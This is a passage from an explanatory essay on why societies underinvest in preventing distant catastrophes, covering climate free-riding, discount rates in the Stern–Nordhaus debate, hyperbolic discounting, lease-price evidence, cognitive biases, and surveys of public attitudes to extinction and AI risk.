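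Pledges under the Paris Agreement are weaker evidence that countries respond to one another than they may seem. The working paper *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* reports that other countries together pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes of cuts for every tonne the United States pledged. But the United States produces about 11 percent of global emissions, so the ratio would be about eight, within that range, even if every country had independently promised the same percentage cut.

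*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments on public opinion in ten large emitters. People became more supportive of ambitious policy in their own country when a foreign government promised to act regardless of what others did, but not when it promised to act only if others did. This resembles how conditional cooperators behave in public-goods games, and it suggests that going first may persuade foreign voters better than bargaining does.

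### After the American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and by then Trump had also ordered the country to leave the underlying UN climate convention. The theories disagree about how other countries should have reacted:

| Theory | Expected reaction to the American withdrawal |
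|---|---|
| Free-riding, if each tonne does the same damage | No change by countries acting alone |
| Free-riding, if each extra tonne does more damage | Others cut slightly more |
| Barrett's treaty model | Remaining members cut less |
| Reciprocity or learning | Others cut less |
| Distributive conflict | Each country follows its own politics |

In the year after the order, none of the other large emitters left. In September 2025, China announced that it would cut its emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035, its first promise of an absolute cut. Two months later, European governments agreed to cut emissions by 90 percent from 1990 levels by 2040, though up to five percentage points of that cut can come from credits bought abroad.

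Some governments also weakened or delayed carbon pricing. Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in spring 2025, after the opposition had campaigned against it for years, but kept the one on industry. The European Union delayed its planned carbon price on heating and road fuel by a year, to 2028. Worries about household bills are a more likely reason for the European delay than fear of American competition, since European houses and petrol stations don't compete with American ones. If governments had mainly feared that competition, they should have started by easing carbon costs for industries such as steel and chemicals.

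By late 2026, climate policy had neither collapsed nor sped up. UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies was the same as a year earlier. Its estimate of warming if countries keep their pledges had risen by 0.1 to 0.3°C, but UNEP had already warned that the American withdrawal alone would add about 0.1°C. Climate Action Tracker says progress has stalled for five years, so the stall must have begun well before Trump returned to office.

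This is evidence against the strong prediction that other countries will defect when the most important one does, but it is much weaker evidence about the remaining theories. Staying in the Paris Agreement places almost no burden on a government, and other governments may expect the United States to return under its next president, as it did in 2021. And both distributive conflict and the simplest version of free-riding predict that most countries will carry on much as before.

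Politicians' complaints about other countries also don't show why their own country delays. After the 2025 UN climate summit, which the United States did not attend, R Street Institute's *The Global Climate Movement's Real Elephant in the Room* blamed China's rising emissions and negotiators who wanted the United States to bear the burden while they offered nothing in return. The US Senate made a similar complaint in 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would limit American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. Senators worried about free riders and senators worried about coal miners and carmakers in their own states could both have voted for that resolution.

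## How much do people discount the future, and is it irrational?

A country with no coal industry and no hope of free-riding might still do little about climate change if its people gave little weight to the distant future. Economists express that weight as a discount rate, and many of them start from a formula that the British mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

r = ρ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for money. Pure time preference, ρ, is the part of r that discounts later wellbeing only because it is later. The yearly growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

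Someone who isn't impatient can still discount the future because they expect later people to be richer and to need the money less. But if ρ is 0.1 percent, η is 1, and climate change makes people 1 percent poorer every year, the discount rate is −0.9 percent, and a loss counts for more the later it comes.

### Stern against Nordhaus

In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, used about 4.3 percent, according to Millennium Post's *What Tomorrow Costs*. A loss of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $15,000 at Nordhaus's, so Stern's rate justifies spending almost 17 times as much to prevent it. Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions,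 while Nordhaus favoured a slower start. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) quotes Nordhaus's complaint that Stern's "radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting".

Impatience accounts for only about half of the gap between the two discount rates. Nordhaus set impatience (ρ) at 1.5 percent and η at 2, so with growth of 1.4 percent his discount rate is 1.5 + 2 × 1.4 = 4.3 percent. The other half of the gap comes from his larger η, which makes a dollar worth much less to richer descendants.

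Nordhaus chose his values to match the returns that investors earn. If money grows at 4.3 percent a year, $15,000 invested today will become $1 million in a century. Someone who spends $100,000 to prevent a $1 million loss a century from now could leave the victims far better off by investing that money for them instead. This is a good argument only if somebody sets up the fund, since otherwise the victims get neither the protection nor the money.

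Nordhaus also argued that Stern's rate leads to absurd results. He imagined a "wrinkle" in the climate that would destroy 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By Stern's method, it would be worth giving up 15 percent of a year's world consumption today to remove it, Nordhaus wrote in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute. The sum is so large because the losses continue forever and Stern's discount rate is only slightly higher than his growth rate, so each year's loss counts almost as much as the one before.

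In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was also sceptical of Stern's low rate, but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they usually admitted. This uncertainty favours a lower rate for more distant losses. Suppose 1.4 and 4.3 percent are equally likely to be right. A $1 million loss in 100 years is then worth either $249,000 or $15,000 today. The average is $132,000, which is what a single rate of about 2 percent would give. Most of that average comes from the lower rate, because the higher rate makes distant losses almost vanish. For a loss in 20 years, the same method gives a rate of about 2.6 percent.

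### Should later wellbeing count for less?

Ramsey thought that ρ should be zero, and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Pigou and the economist Roy Harrod agreed that each generation's wellbeing should count equally. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Leigh points out that discounting lives at even 5 percent a year makes one person alive today worth more than 8 billion people living 500 years from now. Expecting later people to be richer doesn't justify this, because being rich doesn't make someone's life matter less.

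Kenneth Arrow and Tjalling Koopmans worried that a zero rate would ask too much of people alive today. If a sacrifice now would make an endless series of later generations each slightly better off, its total benefit is unlimited, so almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that this shows only that there is a limit to what morality can demand of one generation. Someone can accept that limit and still think that pain in 2126 is as bad as pain today.

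A better reason for a small positive ρ is that there may be nobody left to benefit, which is why Stern used 0.1 percent instead of zero. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought even this rate was at least ten times too high, because it implies an almost 10 percent chance of extinction per century. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (Mintz-Woo 2019) also defends a positive rate, to allow for risks that a model leaves out. Someone who discounts for these reasons is allowing for uncertainty, and may care about future people as much as about people alive today.

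Experts disagree more about ρ than about the final rate. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, contacted 627 academics who had published on the subject in leading economics journals, and 185 of them gave figures for long-term public projects:

| | Median answer | Mean answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5 percent | 1.1 percent | 0 to 8 percent |
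| How fast extra income loses value (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth per person (g) | 1.6 percent | 1.7 percent | −2 to 5 percent |
| Recommended discount rate | 2 percent | 2.3 percent | 0 to 10 percent |

For ρ, 38 percent of the experts chose 0.1 percent or less. Yet more than three quarters found an overall rate of 2 percent acceptable, which would make the $1 million loss equivalent to $138,000 today. Many didn't follow Ramsey's formula. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own answers into it, the rates averaged 3.5 percent, more than a percentage point above the average rate the experts recommended. Experts who commented on uncertainty or on the growing scarcity of nature tended to recommend lower rates.

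### Impatience and inconsistency

These are opinions about what governments should do. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) examined how patient people are in their own lives, using a survey of 13,629 people in 61 countries. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. The survey then offered those who took the $500 a later payment of $600 and, if they still refused to wait, $750. It offered those who chose to wait a later payment of only $510 and, if they still chose to wait, $505. In other countries the amounts were in local currency and in proportion to local incomes. Everyone also answered questions about payments they would have to make.

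On a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (never patient), the average score was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Scores varied far more within countries than between them. The choices were hypothetical, though Ruggeri and colleagues cite evidence that people choose much the same way when the money is real.

Experiments like this often find very high discount rates. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of many such experiments that puts the average at about 33 percent a year, whereas models of whole economies usually assume about 5 percent. At 33 percent, a loss of $1 million in 20 years counts as only about $3,300 today.

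Being impatient isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who would rather have a good holiday this year than a better one next year may just prefer it that way. Pigou, however, thought people undervalue their own future pleasures because "our telescopic faculty is defective". It is hard to prove that a particular person has made this mistake. Many 70-year-olds wish they had saved more at 30, but at 70 they would enjoy the extra savings without having to give anything up, so their regret doesn't show whether they were wrong at 30.

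A preference that reverses as time passes is a better candidate for irrationality. A constant discount rate reduces a payoff by the same percentage for each extra year of delay, while hyperbolic discounting reduces it by the largest percentage in the first year and by less in each later year. In the simplest version, people divide a payoff by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in years and k measures their impatience. If k is 1, the first year of delay halves the payoff's value, but the sixth removes only a seventh of what is left.

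Suppose a homeowner with a k of 1 can pay $1,000 for a flood barrier that will save her $1,500 a year later:

| When she would pay | How the cost looks today | How the saving looks today | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $750 | Don't buy |
| In five years | $167 | $214 | Buy |

She plans to buy the barrier in five years, but when the time comes she will face the choice in the first row and put it off again, although she has learned nothing new. If she could, she would sign a contract today that forced her to buy it. A neighbour who discounts at a constant 60 percent a year would refuse the barrier in both cases. He may be short-sighted, but his choices are consistent and he gets what he wants, whereas she fails by her own standards because she keeps breaking her plans.

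Some reversals have rational explanations. Someone may take $500 today over $550 in a year because they don't trust the other side to pay later, but prefer $550 in two years to $500 in one year because both of those payments depend on a promise. Someone short of cash this month may make the same choices.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested for this reversal and four other inconsistencies, and slightly more than half of the participants showed at least one. Where inflation was high, people were more impatient but showed fewer reversals, because they consistently chose to take the money early. That choice is sensible when money is losing its value, so someone can be very impatient without being inconsistent.

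About 40 percent of people discounted gains more than losses, which was the most common inconsistency. They would take $500 now instead of $550 in a year, but would also pay $500 now to avoid paying $550 in a year. Preventing a disaster is much more like the second choice, so experiments in which people wait for a reward probably understate how much people care about future harm.

### What house prices show about the next century

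Some property buyers pay for benefits a hundred years away, which is longer than anyone could run an experiment. Most flats in England and Wales are sold on a lease, which gives the buyer the flat for a fixed number of years before it returns to the landlord. Others are sold as freeholds, which last for ever. The price difference between a 100-year lease and a freehold is therefore what buyers will pay today for the use of the flat from the 2120s onwards.

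Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of almost 1.4 million flats sold between 2004 and 2013, controlling for location, size, age and other features:

| Years left on the lease | Price compared with a freehold |
|---|---|
| 80 to 99 | 16 percent lower |
| 100 to 124 | 10 percent lower |
| 125 to 149 | 8 percent lower |
| 150 to 300 | 3 percent lower |
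| 700 or more | About the same |

In Singapore, flats and houses with 96 to 100 years left sold for about 12 percent less than freeholds.

If buyers discount rent at a rate r and expect it to grow at g, the share of a freehold's value that comes after T years is e^(−(r−g)T). A 12 percent price difference at 100 years means that r − g is about 2.1 percent. Rents grow by about 0.5 percent a year after inflation, so buyers discount rent a century away at about 2.6 percent. If they used 6.5 percent, a cautious estimate of the usual return on housing, the price difference would be only about 1 percent, even with rents growing by 2 percent a year.

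Flats with short leases might sell for less because they are worse flats. Giglio and colleagues checked this with about 29,000 rental listings in London and found that tenants paid similar rents whatever the length of the lease. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British study with public records and got the same basic result, but the price difference disappeared when they compared flats within the same building or with the same original length of lease. If lease length made no difference to the price, buyers would be giving almost no weight to the next century. More likely, the British data can't settle the question. The Singapore results still stand, and Bracke (2017), in *The Time Value of Housing*, found a discount rate of about 3 percent above rent growth at 100 years in older British sales.

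### One's own future and other people's

Even if buyers do discount the next century at 2.6 percent, they may not care about the people who will live in it. A selfish buyer with no children still has a reason to care about rents in the 2120s, because they affect the lease's resale price, just as the old farmer has a reason to look after soil he will one day sell. If people pay for distant benefits they can own and sell but neglect those they can't, such as a stable climate, the neglect has less to do with how distant the benefits are than with who gets them.

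Experiments about waiting for money measure how people treat their own future, and good reasons for impatience about that may not apply to anyone else's. Growiec and Prettner show this with a simple model in which everyone has a yearly chance *m* of dying and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of becoming extinct. A selfish person should discount the future at about *m* + *M* a year, since either event would prevent them from enjoying it. But people who care about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family whose births replace its deaths, should discount only at *M*. If *m* is 1 percent and *M* is 0.1 percent, caring about descendants this way lowers the discount rate from about 1.1 percent to 0.1 percent.

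Discounting by a generation also differs morally from discounting by one person. Someone who spends their savings at 30 makes only themselves poorer at 70, but a generation that burns coal because it discounts the future harms other people, as Gardiner argued. Parents may favour their own children over strangers, but that is a reason to give less weight to people they are less close to, not to people who live later. Favouring one's children is also a better excuse for not helping strangers than for harming them.

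### Does the fear of extinction make people give up on preventing it?

Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that a higher risk of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. If people come to believe that the yearly risk is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the chance they see of anyone being alive in 50 years to benefit from an investment falls from 95 to 61 percent. They should therefore invest less and consume more today. Having children doesn't restore the incentive to invest, because extinction would kill the children too. Growiec and Prettner think this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and disasters caused by AI.

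The logic is sound for a sea wall, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone by 2050 has little reason to pay for flood protection in 2080. But spending on preventing extinction can lower *M* itself. Growiec and Prettner accept that their argument fails if people believe that a particular measure will reduce the risk. That is a large exception, because reducing the risk is the purpose of prevention.

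A higher risk can then make prevention more or less valuable, depending on what happens afterwards. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same risk of extinction. The first three rows below follow from his formulas. The last assumes instead that if humanity survives this century, the risk drops to 0.1 percent per century. Values are in centuries of human life.

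| What the spending achieves | Value if the risk this century is 20 percent | Value if it is 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk this century only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowers the risk this century by one percentage point | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Halves the risk in every century | 5 | 50 |
| Halves the risk this century, after which humanity is almost safe | 100 | 10 |

In the second and third rows, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable, because people who survive this century will probably die in one of the next few. In the last row, it makes prevention more valuable, because those who survive have a very long future. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far. Jones's model resembles the last row because the danger comes once and the survivors live out their normal lives. A higher risk justified more spending in that model too.

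Even the lowest figure in the table, 0.05, equals five years of life for all of humanity. A measure that achieved this would be worth a great deal of money, so a high risk could make prevention less valuable without making it a bad investment.

The paradox is an even weaker explanation of why societies do so little now. Growiec and Prettner themselves write that politicians behave as if the risk of extinction were close to zero, and a risk that people ignore can't make them impatient. Even if they took seriously Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, it would raise their discount rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

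Their work also does not imply that people should accept the risk. Their paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much danger from AI would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. If η is above 1, very little would be, however fast the growth, because extra income loses value so quickly that no amount of it makes up for a substantial chance of extinction.

### A century away and twenty years away

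How much discounting can explain depends mostly on when the harm will come. The table shows what a loss of $1 million counts as today:

| Yearly discount rate | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 20 years | Loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 percent (Stern) | $870,000 | $757,000 | $249,000 |
| 4.3 percent (Nordhaus) | $656,000 | $431,000 | $15,000 |
| 33 percent (average in experiments) | $58,000 | $3,300 | Less than a cent |

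For harms a century away, discounting could explain nearly all of the shortfall. A government that used Nordhaus's rate of 4.3 percent would spend a small fraction of what Stern recommended, and by its own standard it wouldn't be doing too little. But it may be giving less weight to losses because they fall on later generations, which is hard to distinguish from leaving costs to them.

For harms within twenty years, choosing Stern's discount rate over Nordhaus's changes the value of prevention by less than a factor of two. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to come that soon, and Jones's average budget for reducing it is hundreds of times what grantmakers spend. Discounting at either rate explains almost none of that gap.

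Discounting could explain why societies do so little about long-term risks only if people used the very high rates found in experiments. At 33 percent a year, hardly any measure that paid off in twenty years would be worth its cost. But millions of people save for a pension at ordinary rates of return, which they would never do if they discounted everything at that rate. Governments don't use such high rates either. At the rates most American agencies use, Shulman and Thornley's package is worth its cost to living Americans. A government that refuses to pay for it must therefore have some other reason, such as doubting that the danger is real or that the money would reduce it.

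## Do people misjudge distant risks, or see them and rank them low?

Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely has little reason to pay to prevent it, however patient or unselfish they are. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), collects errors of judgement found in psychology experiments and argues that they also distort how people think about the largest dangers. If such errors explain why societies do so little, studies should find that people underestimate these dangers and want more done once their mistakes are corrected.

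### The case for error

People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Many people on flood plains refuse even heavily subsidised insurance, and they seem to prepare only for floods no bigger than the worst they remember. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate that risk too.

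People are also too optimistic about their own plans. In another study, psychology students took 55 days on average to finish a thesis, 22 days longer than they had predicted and a week longer than their worst-case estimate. People also tend to believe that climate change will harm others more than it harms them, according to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*. But an American who believes this may be right, since many poorer and hotter countries are more vulnerable.

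Two other errors matter more here because they affect how large a danger seems. The first, scope neglect, is giving too little weight to the number of victims. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If 100 million households paid these amounts, they would spend $4 million per bird to save 2,000 birds but $44,000 per bird to save 200,000.

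People's concern also fails to grow in proportion to the number of lives at risk. Yudkowsky cites a study in which the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose 600-fold, but the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold. *The Risks We Dread* reports experiments in which people were more afraid of a disease that killed 100 people than of one that killed 10, but no more afraid of one that killed 1,000. Losing €1,000 upset them more than losing €100, so they understood the numbers well enough.

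Some people may have answered with what they would give to any good environmental cause, rather than what they think the birds or lives are worth. But if voters treat budgets for preventing disasters the same way, they will support about as much spending against a pandemic that could kill ten million people as against one that could kill a billion.

The second error is underestimating exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. If cases of a disease double every three days, there will be 32 times as many after 15 days. Someone who expects the same number of new cases every three days will predict only six times as many. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five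 days. The estimates rose in almost a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

Faster growth makes the error worse. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases of a disease there would be after a month if it started with just under 1,000 and grew by 26 percent a day. The right answer was 999,253, but the median guess was 15,000. When the researchers described almost the same growth as doubling every three days, the median guess rose to 256,000.

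Lammers and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that correcting a mistake can change what people want. In one experiment, they told some participants that cases were doubling every three days and that many people forget this. In another, they asked some participants to estimate future cases in three-day steps instead of all at once, which raised the final estimates by 173 percent. In both experiments, these participants supported social distancing more than the others did. But the danger was only days away and threatened the participants themselves, and the researchers measured opinions, not whether anyone stayed at home.

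This error can't explain much about climate change, since global emissions now grow by less than 1 percent a year. It may matter more for AI, if AI systems speed up the development of their successors.

We also can't tell from a list of biases whether people underestimate a danger overall, because some biases make people overestimate it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which professional forecasters thought that a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was more likely than a break in relations alone. Two events together can't be more likely than one of them, but the extra detail made the combination more believable. Films about killer robots could make an AI catastrophe seem more likely in the same way.

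### How likely do people think extinction is?

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median American participant put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. In an earlier survey, the median estimate from 80 experts on extinction risk was 6 percent. The samples were small and answers depend on the question's wording, but these results give no sign that people think the danger is negligible.

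When participants in a second American survey ranked eight issues by how much society should prioritise them, preventing extinction still came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. When Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority, the median answers were 30 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China.

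That ranking isn't necessarily a mistake. A 5 percent risk spread evenly over a century would be about 0.5 percent per decade, roughly five times an American's risk of dying in a car accident in a decade, so it makes sense to rank extinction above car crashes. Putting healthcare first is also reasonable for someone who thinks the money would achieve more there. Over 92 percent of participants in the first American survey said humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction, but the researchers didn't ask how much they thought a given amount of money would achieve.

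Two attempts to change people's priorities failed. In one experiment, participants first said how likely a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be before it deserved top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median probability at which they would give extinction top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 percent. But when they then chose between preventing extinction and dealing with current problems, their preferences hardly changed. In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. This didn't change their priorities either, and they gave lower estimates of the risk than people without the training.

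Priorities did change with how researchers asked about them. In the first American survey, 63 percent of participants agreed, when asked about extinction by itself, that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median participant wanted the world to spend 11 percent of its income on this, more than the average optimal spending on AI risk in Jones's simulations, which was 8.1 percent of GDP. The median estimate of what the world already spent was 2 percent, which would be more than $2 trillion a year. Some participants may have counted clean energy or defence, but people who assume that governments already spend so much may feel little need to demand more.

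People may also care mostly about the deaths an extinction would cause, and much less about the loss of future generations. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked Britons to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Of those who ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst, only 23 percent thought the difference between the second and third was larger than the difference between the first and second. If only deaths count, the other 77 percent were right, because the smaller catastrophe kills 80 percent of people and extinction adds only the remaining 20 percent. But when the researchers reminded another group that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, 50 percent thought the difference between the second and third was larger. Many people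 therefore seem to care about future generations but not to think of them unless reminded.

### Does the danger feel too far away?

The most popular psychological explanation for inaction on climate change is psychological distance, or how far away an event feels in time, place, social relation or likelihood. On this view, people do little because they picture climate change as something that will happen to strangers or polar bears decades from now. Campaigners therefore often try to make it feel closer, for example by telling people how many more hot days their town will have.

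In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the evidence and found little support for the explanation that people see climate change as distant. In most of the 27 opinion polls they examined from around the world, people saw it as happening now and nearby. In 1997, almost half of Americans already believed climate change was happening, according to psychologist Ben Newell's article about the review, *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (UNSW, 2023).

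People who saw climate change as more distant did not consistently do less about it, and in some studies those who thought it mainly affected faraway places were more willing to act. Van Valkengoed and colleagues also looked at 30 studies of attempts to make climate change feel closer, such as showing videos of local damage instead of damage abroad. These attempts did not reliably increase action.

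A larger experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, gave slightly more encouraging results. It tested 11 ways of changing people's views on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer did most to strengthen the belief that it is a serious threat, a result that *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites in defence of the approach. But the gain was only about 2 percentage points, and none of the 11 methods made participants do more of a tedious task that would have real trees planted. There may have been little room to change opinions, because belief in climate change already averaged 86 percent and support for climate policies 72 percent.

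The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the same idea for AI in March 2024, with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many kinds of jobs, with each group given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no forecast. People given earlier dates were generally no more worried about losing jobs to AI and no more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

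Reading any one of the three forecasts slightly raised concern about unemployment on average. But when the researchers looked at each group separately, only the most distant forecast, for 2060, significantly increased worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found this forecast more believable, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). That seems plausible, since someone who read in early 2024 that AI would replace teachers and nurses within two years had good reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would react to an early date that they believed.

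More recent surveys suggest that many people already expect AI to affect them soon. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median member of the American public and the median expert both expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026), Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues found that the average American worker saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to AI within two years. If people with these expectations ignore AI, it is unlikely to be because it seems far away.

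### Warnings about extinction and worries about jobs

People worry more about AI's effect on jobs, or about biased decisions and misinformation, than about extinction. Some critics have argued that warnings about extinction distract the public from such present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

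Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline statistically significant result, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such results don't show whether talk of extinction draws governments' attention and research money away from present harms.

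The ratings also help explain why people put extinction lower on the list. In the third experiment, they thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and that a catastrophe was less likely within ten years. That is reasonable, since some of the present harms are already happening. But they rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as that of the present harms. This looks like scope neglect, though a ten-point scale leaves little room to show that extinction would be thousands of times worse than biased hiring.

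Campaigners for AI regulation have noticed the same pattern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want to mobilise the public, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers blame people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth and lack of personal experience of the danger. But the result would be the same if people simply thought extinction was less likely than losing their job. Researchers could tell these explanations apart only by comparing responses from people who thought the two were equally likely.

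### Worried, but more worried about other things

In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of people were concerned about humans losing control of AI. But in their own survey on important problems, conducted in June 2025 with about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

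American polls from 2026, such as Navigator's, show a similar gap. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May, reports that AI wasn't among Americans' 20 most important issues. But AI was rising faster than any other issue in a January survey by the polling firm Blue Rose, so its rank may have changed since.

The gap between worry and priority is better documented for climate change. Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, compared American polls from 2007 to 2024. About 60 percent of people worried about global warming, but only about 35 percent called it a top priority for the president and Congress, while about 75 percent said the same of the economy. In years when more people prioritized the economy, fewer tended to prioritize the climate.

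Part of this gap comes from the questions, since the 60 percent includes everyone who worried "a fair amount", a much lower bar than calling something a top priority. The difference between climate change and the economy is more informative, because people answered the same question about both. It could arise because a recession takes away people's own income, while most of the damage from their country's emissions falls on others. Yoon and Yang offer a different explanation, based on how people learn about each problem.

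### How learning from others can push an issue down the list

People notice high prices and lost jobs for themselves, but they learn about climate change mostly from others. Yoon and Yang built a model of two equally large groups, such as the supporters of two parties, that have to choose between two equally serious problems. In each group, the share of people who worry about a problem gradually moves towards:

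(1 − s) × I + s × f(X)

Here I measures how serious the problem is, as the share of people who would worry if everyone judged by their own experience. The variable x is the share of worried people among those a person listens to, and s is how much people rely on others instead of their own experience. The function f represents conformity by giving the majority more influence than its share of the group. With a common version of f, x³/(x³ + (1 − x)³), a group influences its members as if 77 percent were worried when 60 percent are, and as if 23 percent were worried when 40 percent are.

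In Yoon and Yang's main example, I is 75 percent for both problems, while s is 0.9 for climate change and 0.4 for the economy. People listen only to their own group, and at the start 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other worry about climate change. In the less worried group, conformity alone would lower the share from 45 percent to about 35 percent, so worry moves towards 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 35 = 39 percent. As worry falls, the pressure to conform lowers it further. The same process raises worry in the other group.

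Worry about the economy also starts at 45 percent in one of the groups, but there it moves towards 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 35 = 59 percent. People's own experience outweighs the pressure to conform, so worry rises in both groups. With the conformity formula above, the example ends like this:

| Problem | Worried in the first group | Worried in the second group | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 97 percent | 8 percent | 53 percent |
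| The economy | 85 percent | 85 percent | 85 percent |

A majority worries about climate change, but more people worry about the economy. In the model, this difference gives climate change only about a 22 percent chance of coming first. In the second group, 92 percent end up unworried about a serious problem, even though nobody has misread their own experience.

The model also predicts delay when a problem grows slowly. If almost nobody worries at first, people keep hearing from others that there is nothing to worry about, even as their own experience gets worse. The more they rely on others, the longer worry takes to catch up with the danger. If s is 0.9, it never does, and only about 10 percent of people end up worried even when the problem is as serious as it can be.

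Yoon and Yang suggest giving people something closer to direct experience, for instance with interactive climate simulators, and getting the two groups to listen to each other. In their model, the groups never split over climate change if, from the start, people give members of the other group a fifth as much weight as members of their own. Once the groups have split, that weight changes almost nothing, but raising it to a half brings them back together. If the model is right, small programmes to bring opposing parties together could fail even if larger ones would work.

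Nobody has tested whether the process described in this model causes the gap in the polls. Yoon and Yang chose the numbers to illustrate the idea and say they are "not calibrated to data". They do cite a finding that Democrats and Republicans who had suffered more from Covid-19 differed less in their concern about it. That fits the model, but an experiment that changed how much people relied on their own group would be much better evidence. The model also leaves out what each policy costs and who pays, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from learning rather than from self-interest.

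The split between groups doesn't fit AI very well so far. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, note that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. The prediction about delay may fit better, because most people have no direct experience of AI's most serious dangers and have to rely on what others tell them.

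### What people think other people want

Learning from others works badly when people misjudge what others think. Yudkowsky describes a 1960s experiment in which smoke seeped under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of those waiting alone, 75 percent reported it. If three people had each been that likely to report it independently, at least one would have done so about 98 percent of the time, but someone did in only 38 percent of groups of three. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, the real participant reported it only 10 percent of the time.

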